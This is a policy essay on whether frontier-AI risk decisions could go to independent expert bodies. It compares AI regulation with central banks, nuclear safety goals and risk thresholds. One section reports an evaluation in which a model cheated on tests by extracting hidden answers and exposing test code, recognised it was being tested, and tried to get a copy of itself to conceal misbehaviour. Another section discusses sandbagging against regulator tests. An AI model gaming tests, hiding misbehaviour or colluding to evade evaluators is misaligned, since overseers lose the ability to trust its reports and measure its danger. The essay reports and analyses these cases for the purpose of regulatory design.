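| Risk thresholds should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| They should rest on thresholds from other dangerous industries | 0.61 |
| They should rest on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| They should rest on the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving | −0.02 |
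| Exceeding a risk threshold should strictly rule out release | 0.00 |

The experts wanted a limit and reasons for it, but no method of choosing the limit had strong support. They were neutral about a strict ban, mainly because they didn't trust current estimates of risk. They tended to agree (0.90) that, for risks between acceptable and unacceptable, companies should add safeguards unless the costs were grossly disproportionate to the benefits. That is at least a rule for weighing costs against benefits, although somebody still has to decide what counts as grossly disproportionate.

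The experts strongly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments alone set them (−0.42). They favoured panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Of six possible sources of advice, they rated academic and research institutions highest (1.43) and the general public lowest (0.66). Some said the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a fair concern about deciding how to test a model, but less fair about deciding how much delay or danger to accept, since the public will have to live with the results.

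Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation, but it is weak evidence of public opinion because it had only 45 participants, who were self-selected, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the expert survey was biased too, because they never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea.

Leaders disagree more openly about how much speed to give up for safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate on how fast it advances in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Two weeks later President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Yet within days he signed the White House Accord on monitoring and auditing AI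 models. He was apparently willing to support safeguards but not to slow down for safety. An independent body would have to choose between his position and Amodei's, and whichever it chose, about half the country might see it as taking sides.

### What governments could do in the meantime

Public disagreement over how much of AI's benefit to give up for greater safety is a reason to leave the decision with someone voters can remove. Governments can still act without that agreement. A minister can set a limit on dangerous capabilities and lose an election over it. If no public authority sets a limit, companies will keep making that tradeoff themselves.

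Governments could let experts advise before giving them power to decide. Before 1997 the Bank of England advised the Chancellor on interest rates, and its published views made this, in Lilley's words, advice that "Chancellors cannot easily refuse". Inflation stayed below 4% for almost 60 months. In February 1997 Brown said the Bank should first build a successful record as an adviser, although he gave it control of interest rates days after winning the election. An AI institute could publish a recommendation before each major release, and ministers could say publicly whether they accepted it. Voters would then see what each side was willing to give up, and the institute would build a record before anyone had to decide whether to give it more power.

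Advice can also help when people agree on a goal but nobody wants to give anything up for it. Tucker's example is the closure of American military bases. Members of Congress couldn't agree on which bases to close because none of them wanted to lose one in their own district or state, so they set up a commission to propose a list and, in effect, took its advice.

Another option is to delegate only the part that people agree on. A body could start with one danger, such as help with making biological weapons, and with duties that cost little, such as testing and reporting. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that a company should tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability line (1.16), though those from the private sector agreed much less strongly (0.50) than the rest (1.33). A narrow remit leaves other dangers uncovered, and a legislature might use it as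 an excuse to stop there. The legislature could make the powers temporary so that it has to reconsider them.

Citizens' assemblies could directly help decide what people should give up to reach a goal. Organisers choose members by lottery to resemble the population, and the members hear evidence and debate before they vote. In 2020 about 100 people took part in Climate Assembly UK, which six parliamentary committees had commissioned. Parliament had already committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050, so the assembly considered how to get there and who should pay. Among other measures, it recommended a tax that rises as people fly more often and further, which 80% of the members who voted on it supported.

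A citizens' assembly on AI could ask its members how long they would delay a useful system for a given reduction in risk. This would answer the worry about technical knowledge better than an open consultation, because members would have time to question experts from different sides. But a hundred people can't bind everyone else, and politicians can ignore what they recommend, as when British ministers never introduced the flight tax.

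## Can the goal be written down and progress towards it measured?

Once people agree on a goal, a legislature still has to put it into words that officials can follow and outsiders can check. Tucker argues that politicians have less to gain from choosing the officials when the goal is written this way. A government could fill the Bank of England's committee with people who privately prefer 4% inflation, but the governor would have to explain himself in an open letter as soon as inflation passed 3%.

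### From 2% to "just and reasonable"

An inflation target is about as clear as a mandate gets. The Office for National Statistics calculates the inflation rate, so the Bank isn't judged on its own figures. The rate also directly measures the rise in prices that people want the Bank to prevent.

A target can be easy to measure and still be a poor guide to whether officials are achieving their goal. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government tried to bring down inflation by setting targets for the growth of the money supply, which statisticians could measure every month. The money supply grew much faster than the targets allowed, yet inflation fell from over 20% in the spring of 1980 to below 5% in 1983. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had warned in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. Economists now call this Goodhart's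 law.

The standards that Tucker collects from American statutes are at the other extreme. The communications regulator must serve the "public interest", the Federal Reserve must look after the "safety and soundness" of banking groups, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must ensure that utilities' charges are "just and reasonable". If a pipeline company asks to charge 8% more, one commissioner might approve, thinking investors need a better return, while another might refuse, thinking households already pay too much. Both can defend their vote as just and reasonable, and a legislator reviewing the decision has no benchmark to judge it against.

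Vague words let officials deal with cases that no legislator foresaw, and after decades of rulings even "just and reasonable" can acquire a fairly predictable meaning. But officials and judges have supplied that meaning, and they can change it. Tucker's example is American competition law, whose statutes are very vague about their purpose. Judges once followed the Harvard School, which distrusted markets with only a few large firms. They later switched to the Chicago School, which worried much less about size as long as consumers didn't pay more. The switch changed which mergers could go ahead across the economy, and Tucker objects that elected representatives never made that decision.

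Stating an agency's objectives precisely doesn't help much if there are too many of them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has separate objectives to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition. Each is reasonable, but Tucker points out that the law sets no standard for any of them and no weights for trading them off against each other.

### Choosing how bad a shock to survive

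Financial stability is harder to measure, because trouble may be building up during a quiet year. Tucker says nobody has proposed an objective for smoothing out booms and slumps in lending that outsiders could monitor. He therefore prefers a standard of resilience, which politicians would choose or approve after considering its long-run costs.

Suppose Parliament decides that banks must be able to keep lending through a recession in which unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by a third. Supervisors estimate how much each bank would lose. One bank has capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, worth 14% of its loans. Its losses in the recession would reduce that to 6%. If a bank needs 7% to keep lending, this one fails the test and has to raise capital worth another 1% of its loans now. If Parliament had chosen a worse recession, the bank would need more capital, and its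 customers would probably pay more for loans.

With this standard, legislators can judge the supervisors before a crisis by asking how many banks would fail the test and what the supervisors have done about it. The standard also limits the supervisors' job. If households borrowed so much that the economy grew slowly for years, but no bank was threatened, Tucker would leave the problem to elected ministers, perhaps with the central bank's public advice.

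A bank stress test is only as reliable as its estimate of losses. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed seven. Both of the Irish banks they tested passed, and four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

### The nuclear regulator's safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent longer than almost any other agency trying to quantify the risk of a rare disaster. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes that history. In 1954 Congress told the NRC's predecessor to provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, and left the experts to work out what that meant. For two decades they had no way to calculate how likely an accident was, so they made cautious assumptions and required several layers of protection.

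In 1975 the NRC published a study that estimated accident risks for American reactors. Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission told the NRC to be clearer about its safety objectives. The NRC's advisory committee proposed trial figures in 1980, some based on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant producing 10 billion kilowatt-hours killed an estimated 10 to 200 people, so the committee suggested an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, with a goal of fewer than two.

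The NRC's safety goals, adopted in 1986, compare the danger from a reactor with dangers that people already live with, as a later NRC policy paper explains. For somebody living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of being killed in any other accident. The risk of dying from cancer caused by running the plant should also be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying from cancer with any other cause. If other accidents kill about 5 people in 10,000 each year, the first goal allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million.

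An engineer can't look at a pump and see whether it meets a goal of 1 in 2 million, so the NRC needed figures closer to the machinery. It ended up with a ladder:

| What the figure limits | The figure |
|---|---|
| Risk of prompt death for people near the plant | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
| Risk of fatal cancer for people in the area | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes |
| A large release of radioactive material | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor each year |
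| Severe damage to the reactor core | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year |

The objectives were not fully consistent with each other. For new designs, the NRC accepted a further objective that the containment building should fail in no more than 1 in 10 core accidents. A plant that only just met this limit and the core damage figure would have a large release about once in 100,000 years, ten times the rate in the table.

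The NRC's staff also had to decide what counted as a "large" release. The commissioners had thought that the 1 in 1,000,000 figure was at most ten times stricter than the health goals. The staff calculated that any definition would make it at least hundreds of times stricter. In 1993 they recommended giving up on the definition, and the advisory committee agreed.

In 1990 the commissioners decided that the calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They used the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, but still decided case by case whether a particular plant gave adequate protection. They also agreed that how well people run a plant is vital to its safety, although nobody could quantify it in the same way.

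Some evidence suggests this caution was justified. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, compared two nuclear plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. According to the first calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the difference fell to a factor of two. The group criticizes the industry and may well have picked a striking case. Still, engineers had far more information about those reactors than anybody has about how terrorists would use an AI model.

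The NRC has numerical goals that it doesn't enforce against individual plants. This is less than Tucker asks for, but better than the words "adequate protection" alone. Critics can point to a goal and argue that a regulation is too weak to meet it, or that it is needlessly strict because plants already do better.

### From a tolerated risk to a capability line

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI developers have started with limits based on what a model can do, while safety-critical industries usually limit the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for instance, a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. A developer that considers only whether an ability *could* lead to a catastrophe may set its limit too strictly, because it ignores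 whatever else might prevent the harm. It may also unknowingly set two limits that allow very different amounts of risk.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung explain how to start from a risk threshold instead and derive a capability line from it. This requires a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI ability to the harm. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, getting the materials, producing the weapon and releasing it. The regulator or company uses the risk model to estimate how capable an AI would have to be for the risk to pass the threshold, and draws the line there. The risk model also helps show which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

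Suppose a legislature is willing to tolerate an added 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a mass-casualty attack that would not have succeeded without AI. (That figure is a political choice, and no risk model can supply it.) Suppose also that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 20 × 1 in 100,000, or 2 in 10,000. If AI multiplies each group's chance of success by *m*, then:

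Added risk = 2 in 10,000 × (*m* − 1)

This reaches 1 in 10,000 when *m* is 1.5. The line therefore falls at the level of ability where AI makes an attempt one and a half times as likely to succeed. But the answer depends heavily on how likely the attempts were to succeed in the first place:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds without AI | Yearly chance of an attack without AI | The line falls where AI multiplies success by |
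|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 | 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 | 1.05 |

With the top row, a developer could release a model that made attackers five times as effective. With the bottom row, a model slightly more useful than a search engine would cross the line. Successful attacks of this kind are so rare that experts applying the same law could easily disagree by a factor of ten in either direction.

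A limit on the percentage increase, such as a rule that no model may make attacks more than 50% likelier, would avoid the need for a baseline but allow the most additional harm where the danger was already greatest. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung explain, 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

The number of attempts matters as well. If AI encouraged 30 groups to try each year instead of 20, it would use up the legislature's whole allowance even if it didn't improve any group's chances. Safeguards can reduce the added risk. A model that tripled an attacker's chances would be well over the line, but if its safeguards stopped 15 of the 20 groups from getting any help, the added risk would be exactly 1 in 10,000.

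It is also unclear what "without AI" means when AI models are already widely used. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers compare a new model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others compare it with their own last model or a competitor's. Comparing each model with the last one can hide a large increase. Suppose each new model makes attackers 1.2 times as effective as the model before it. In the middle row of the table, the first adds 0.4 in 10,000, which is acceptable, and each of the next four also adds less than 1 in 10,000. Together, the five models add almost 3 in 10,000, about three times what the legislature was willing to tolerate. A mandate would need to fix the baseline at a date, or at least prevent developers from choosing their own.

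No single organisation has all the information the calculation needs. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while intelligence agencies know more about who is planning attacks. This is one of the better arguments for a public body, which could see both kinds of information. A company has to guess at what the agencies know, and has an obvious interest in guessing low. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* suggests asking different assessors to estimate different steps in the chain, so that none of them produces the total.

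A line that could be anywhere from 1.05 to 6 shouldn't automatically permit or forbid a release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung don't propose that it should; they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, much as the NRC does. But trying to set the line is still useful because it makes disagreements more specific. Two experts who disagree about whether a model is "too dangerous" can fill in the table and find out whether they differ on the number of attackers, the attackers' chances of success or the help that the model provides. Researchers can try to measure the last of these.

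### How much do novices gain in the laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best public attempt so far. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. About half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a kind that researchers use to deliver genes.

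The main test was whether people could complete three of the steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is too few successes to show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

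If the invented line is 6, the whole interval lies below it. If the line is 1.05, the model has probably crossed it, though that isn't certain. If the line is 1.5, the estimate falls just short, but the interval runs from AI being a hindrance to AI being well over the line. So one of the most careful experiments in the field can't show which side of that line the model is on.

A larger trial would help, but it would need many more people. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the three steps, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They had expected nearly 19% of the internet group to succeed, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, a standard calculation suggests that detecting a 1.5-fold improvement would take more than 800 people in each group. They would need laboratory space for weeks, and the models would be out of date by the time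 the results came in. OpenAI released GPT-5 while this trial was still running.

The answer also depends on what officials count. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and more of them than of those without AI reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An official would see a fairly consistent benefit from AI when measuring progress, but none when measuring completed projects. A mandate that referred only to "meaningful assistance" would allow either measure.

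None of this measures how likely an attack is to succeed. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and nobody tried to make anything harmful. AI's effect could also compound across tasks. If an attack required three independent steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate for the three steps in the trial was lower, at 1.32. A skilled attacker might know much better than a novice which of a model's answers to trust. Participants often asked for the wrong DNA fragments because a model had recommended them, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and the models have improved a great deal since.

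### One model, three scores

Software should be easier to measure, because a computer can run the same tests on every model and check the answers. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, using a measure called the 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon can complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself runs.

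But Sol cheated on some tasks. In one it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it submitted work containing code that exposed the hidden tests. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks.

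The uncertainty around each figure was also large. The 95% interval for the lowest ran from 5 to 40 hours, and for the middle one from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable.

If a legislature had drawn its line at 60 hours, Sol would have been safely below it or far above it depending on a scoring rule that most legislators would never have heard of. The usual rule makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do, but less sense for measuring how dangerous it is, because cheating, like breaking into a computer, involves finding a flaw and using it against the owner's wishes. For a line about hacking, a successful cheat might be the most relevant result in the test.

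METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on other test results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well have been right, but it was an expert judgement rather than a measurement. METR's tests also cover software tasks and provide little evidence about whether an attack on a defended network would work, so even a perfectly measured time horizon would be only one of the numbers needed for a risk model.

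### Training to the test

Goodhart's law is likely to cause more trouble for capability lines than it did for the money supply. Once a test decides whether a company may release a product, the company has a reason to care about the score for its own sake. The danger is that developers will train a model to do badly on the test, or not try very hard to bring out what it can do, whereas the usual worry is that they will train it to do well. A developer could teach a model to fail the 200 biology questions that a regulator uses without removing the knowledge behind them. The model would then score below the line, but an attacker who asked in a different way would still get the answer.

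A regulator can make this harder by keeping its questions secret, replacing them often and testing a version of the model without safety restrictions. Hong and colleagues were able to switch off the safety filters, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol and access to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Both groups depended on the companies' cooperation. A public body would need a legal right to the same access.

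Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Shop prices don't change because a statistician is recording them, but a model may behave differently if it sees signs of a test. METR found that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also reported to METR incidents from OpenAI's own use of the model, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

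METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If future models misbehave much less in tests, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A good result could then mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour, and testers couldn't tell which by running more tests of the same kind before release. They would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Inflation targets don't have this problem, because prices can't learn to evade measurement.

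### What a legislature could write down

A legislature could still set a much more precise goal than "safe" or "in the public interest". It could state in law how much risk it will tolerate and require the expert body to work out the capability lines from that, publish the assumptions behind them that don't help attackers, and revise the lines when those assumptions change. Legislators could then see whether a line had moved because of new evidence or because officials had become more willing to accept risk.

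A legislature would have to define carefully which dangers a risk limit covers and over what period. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* notes that a limit on the risk over 12 months would fit the business year, but could leave out biological weapons that take several years to develop. The legislature would also have to choose between one limit for all dangers combined and a separate limit for each. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three kinds of danger from a rocket launch, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total hardly changed, but a launch company could now accept more of one danger if it reduced another. An AI developer with a combined limit could do the same with hacking and biology, which a legislature might not want.

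The law could also borrow Tucker's approach to banks and specify what a model's safeguards have to withstand. For example, it could require that ten skilled testers, given a month and a full description of the safeguards, fail to get usable instructions for any weapon on a list. The body could run this test before every release without knowing how many terrorists there are, and legislators could compare the results from year to year. As with the recession that banks must survive, the test would be only as good as its scenario, and real attackers may be more patient or more numerous than the testers. The test also wouldn't cover a model that causes harm without being asked to, so the body would have to rely more on its own judgement for that danger.

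## Which decisions are too political for experts to make?

A legislature could write a clear law telling an independent agency to close hospitals until it had saved £500 million, and anyone could check whether the agency had done it. But the agency would also be choosing which towns lost their hospitals, and most people would want somebody they could vote out to make that choice. Paul Tucker's fifth criterion therefore rules out independence where officials would have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values, or about who holds political power.

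The criterion is much easier to state than to apply, because nearly every public decision leaves somebody worse off.

### Why not take taxes away from politicians too?

The economist Alan Blinder often had to defend the Federal Reserve's independence when he was its vice chairman in the mid-1990s. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), he recalls the "nasty little thought" that his arguments applied just as well to other policies. He used to say that monetary policy is technical, takes a long time to work, and hurts before it helps, since unemployment rises before inflation falls. All of this is also true of taxes. A tax reform can take years to have its full effect, and in the meantime households and companies have to rearrange their finances. Yet Congress keeps control of every detail of the tax code.

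Value judgements alone don't explain why politicians set taxes while central banks set interest rates. If a lower tax on capital gains would encourage investment but mostly benefit the wealthy, economics can't settle whether to cut it. Blinder points out that monetary policy involves value judgements too. Two members of the Federal Reserve's committee can agree on every forecast and still vote differently because one cares more about unemployment.

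Blinder did find one real difference between interest rates and taxes. People usually think of interest rates as affecting the whole economy, while the details of the tax code help or hurt particular groups. He calls it "a genuine dilemma" whether experts should make decisions that affect particular groups. The case for giving them to experts is that lobbyists do the most damage there, but these decisions also depend most heavily on value judgements, which is a reason to leave them with politicians.

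He concluded that the Federal Reserve should keep its independence and that Congress might extend the model to taxes. He outlined how this could work without endorsing it outright. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, whether to favour saving or home ownership, and how to share the burden between rich and poor. An independent tax authority would then write the details. He thought this might make politicians more accountable, because they would have to state goals that they now leave implicit in inconsistent rules.

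Tucker replies in The Regulatory Review that citizens instinctively know why Blinder's tax authority would be wrong: they don't want independent agencies making big choices about distribution or basic values. He also accepts that no neat boundary separates politics from administration, and that a society can decide what counts as political only through politics. His reply is therefore weaker than it seems, because if a public debate ended in support for the tax authority, he would have little left to object to except that the public had changed its mind.

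A better objection is that many of the political choices in tax are in the details. Suppose Congress decided that the richest tenth of households should pay half of all tax. The authority could meet that goal by taxing high salaries, inheritances or expensive houses, so it would decide whether surgeons, heirs or retired homeowners paid more. A committee that sets a single interest rate has far fewer ways to favor particular groups while meeting its target.

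### Bond-buying and the distribution of wealth

That advantage shrank after 2008. With interest rates close to zero, central banks created money and bought bonds with it. This raised bond prices and lowered long-term interest rates, which encouraged companies to borrow and hire. It also raised the prices of shares and houses, and wealthy households own far more of these than anybody else.

In a 2018 working paper, Bank of England economists Philip Bunn, Alice Pugh and Chris Yeates estimated how the Bank's low interest rates and bond purchases affected British households between 2008 and 2014. The policies left the wealthiest tenth of households about £350,000 better off each than they would otherwise have been, and the least wealthy tenth about £3,000 better off. As a percentage of what each group already had, the gains were broadly similar, so standard measures of inequality barely changed.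 People around retirement age gained most from higher asset prices, while young people gained most from the support to jobs and pay.

Critics can cite the figures in pounds while the Bank cites the percentages, because both come from the same estimates and the data don't show which is the right measure of fairness. The researchers also worked for the Bank, whose policy they were assessing. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In the United States, Olivier Coibion and colleagues found in 2017 that raising interest rates tends to widen gaps in income and spending, which suggests that lower rates can help poorer households through the job market even while making asset owners richer.

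In *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, the philosopher Peter Dietsch (2019) describes a dilemma that these effects create. If independent agencies must not make choices about distributional trade-offs, and monetary policy has large effects on distribution, then governments should end central bank independence. Dietsch thinks this would be as undesirable as leaving the effects unchecked, because independence makes a central bank's promises more credible. He therefore looks for institutional arrangements that would manage the conflict.

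The least disruptive arrangement is for elected governments to use taxes and benefits to offset the central bank's effects on the distribution of wealth. This was the standard answer before 2008, and it lets politicians decide how wealth should be distributed. But it requires a government that is willing to tax the gains, and someone has to be able to tell how much of the rise in a particular house's price the central bank caused.

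A legislature could instead write distribution into the bank's mandate. For example, it could require the bank to choose the tool with the least unequal effects when several would meet the inflation target equally well. That would give officials an instruction where they now have none. A vaguer instruction, such as a duty to "consider inequality", would make matters worse, because officials would have to decide what a fair distribution was.

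The bank could also give money directly to the public, as Mark Blyth and Eric Lonergan proposed in 2014. If every adult received the same sum, the owners of shares and houses would have no built-in advantage. But equal payments are also a choice about distribution, and a very visible one. Many people would ask why unelected officials were giving out money, and why some of it was going to millionaires.

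### Do side effects and small effects count?

Defenders of central banks can try to escape the dilemma by arguing that the condition covers only what officials intend. They can say that central bankers bought bonds to raise inflation and save jobs, and that the gains to shareholders were a by-product. *Legitimacy Challenges to Central Banks* (Dietsch, 2020) treats even unintended effects on inequality and the environment as a threat to legitimacy. That seems right when officials can foresee an effect and have an alternative. Suppose a central bank could reach its inflation target equally well by buying government bonds or the bonds of large companies, including oil producers. When it picks one, it is choosing who will be able to borrow more cheaply.

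A more promising defence is that the choices are small, since Tucker's criterion covers only *big* ones. Without the word "big", it would rule out almost all regulation. A food inspector who closes a dirty restaurant takes away the owner's income, but hardly anyone thinks Parliament should vote on the closure.

But it is hard to say what makes a choice big. One test is whether a finance minister would need a vote in the legislature to move the same amount of money between the same people. Bond-buying on the scale of the 2010s would clearly count as big under that test, but so would an ordinary rise in interest rates, which moves billions from people with mortgages to people with savings. The main difference is that interest rates also fall, so borrowers who lose in one year may gain in another, while someone who never owns a house or a share never gains from higher asset prices.

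The condition therefore works badly as an absolute ban. It is more convincing as a demand that elected politicians should know who gains and who loses, accept this openly, and be able to offset it. By this standard a central bank can stay independent, but it shouldn't start a large new programme that favours particular groups until politicians have agreed to it.

### Why facts cannot fix a safety line

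Even on safety, scientists can't decide from the evidence alone whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the standard argument for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

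Suppose two experts agree that releasing a certain model carries a 1% chance of disaster. If the body restricts the model, there is a 99% chance that the restriction was needless and the public lost the benefits for nothing. Count the harm of a needless restriction as 1. The experts' only disagreement is about how much worse a disaster would be:

| How many times worse is a disaster? | Expected harm from releasing | Expected harm from restricting | Better choice |
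|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% × 50 = 0.5 | 99% × 1 = 0.99 | Release |
| 99 | 1% × 99 = 0.99 | 99% × 1 = 0.99 | Neither |
| 200 | 1% × 200 = 2 | 99% × 1 = 0.99 | Restrict |

Restriction is right only if the disaster would be more than 99 times as bad as a needless restriction. The experts can't learn whether the ratio is 50 or 200 by doing more research into the model, because the ratio depends on how they value lives, medicines, jobs and freedom.

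Facts still matter a great deal. By the same calculation, the first expert would restrict any model with more than about a 2% chance of disaster, and the second any model with more than about 0.5%. If new tests put the chance at 5%, both would restrict the model, and at 0.1% both would release it. Their values decide the outcome only between those two levels. (Some people would reject the calculation altogether, because they think no amount of economic benefit could make up for a risk of human extinction. That is a value judgement too.)

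The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They could report that the chance is 1% and let somebody else decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection. A scientist who reports a figure of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that 1% is the right figure, and has had to judge that the evidence for it was good enough.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed how early these judgements begin. One of her examples is a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Different pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and they disagreed about how many rats had cancer. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who called every doubtful growth a cancer would make dioxin look more dangerous than one who called them all harmless. Calling them cancers makes it more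 likely that industry will pay for needless controls, while calling them harmless makes it more likely that people will be poisoned. Regulators who later read the tumour count would not see that a pathologist had made this choice.

AI testers also face many borderline cases. They must decide whether a model that completes most of an attack before getting stuck has failed, and METR had to decide whether cheating counted as success. Evidence about AI disasters is so thin that a few doubtful cases could completely change the result, though they would hardly affect it if evidence were plentiful.

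### The value choices in an AI capability line

The most obvious choice is how much risk to tolerate. Answers vary widely in other industries. According to *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the British nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Officials have to use judgement across the hundredfold range in between.

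A single figure also obscures whether deaths in one disaster should count for more than the same number of separate deaths. One AI model might contribute to ten separate deaths every year, while another might carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Both cause ten deaths a year on average, but many people would consider the second much worse, and regulators in several industries set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

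Somebody must also decide whose lives count. One of the American nuclear regulator's two safety goals covers people within one mile of a plant, and the other covers people within 50 miles. An AI model can be used anywhere, and the people most exposed to it may live in countries with poor computer security and have no say over where the line is drawn. A national body that answers to its own legislature will be under pressure to give their lives less weight.

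A definition may exclude some harms before anyone calculates the risk. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives an example of one that would include harm from malicious users but exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces. Such exclusions are practical, since almost any technology has too many indirect effects to count. But under this definition, a model that put a million people out of work could pass as safe. A legislature might well want a different body to deal with jobs, in which case it should say so.

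When a body restricts a model, people also lose some of the model's benefits. A patient who dies because a drug arrived two years late will probably never know that a capability line contributed to the delay. Someone has to decide how much weight to give people like this, who can't speak up because nobody can identify them.

Open release raises a different conflict. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. So a body that applied the same risk limit to everyone might let one company sell access to a model on its own servers but forbid another to publish an equally capable one. That could be the right decision on safety grounds, but it would also leave universities, small businesses and foreign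 governments dependent on a few large companies. Experts can measure how easily users can remove the safeguards, but they can't determine from that how much dependence a society should accept.

Capability lines can also move power towards large companies because they can more easily afford to comply. If testing and safeguards for a model cost $50 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend half. A body could exempt small developers, but their models could be just as dangerous.

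The hardest case for Tucker's criterion is a line that stops a company from releasing a model but not from building it. The company then keeps the model's abilities for itself and anyone it chooses, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. If such abilities bring military or political advantages, the people who decide who gets access are shifting political power, which Tucker says independent officials must not do.

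### Who makes these choices now?

Companies currently make most of these decisions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

The companies did particularly badly on deciding how much risk is acceptable. None documented a process for setting its risk tolerance. Almost all scored zero on seeking guidance from outside experts or the public. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning that it draws on research and on information from industry forums, which is not the same as asking the public.

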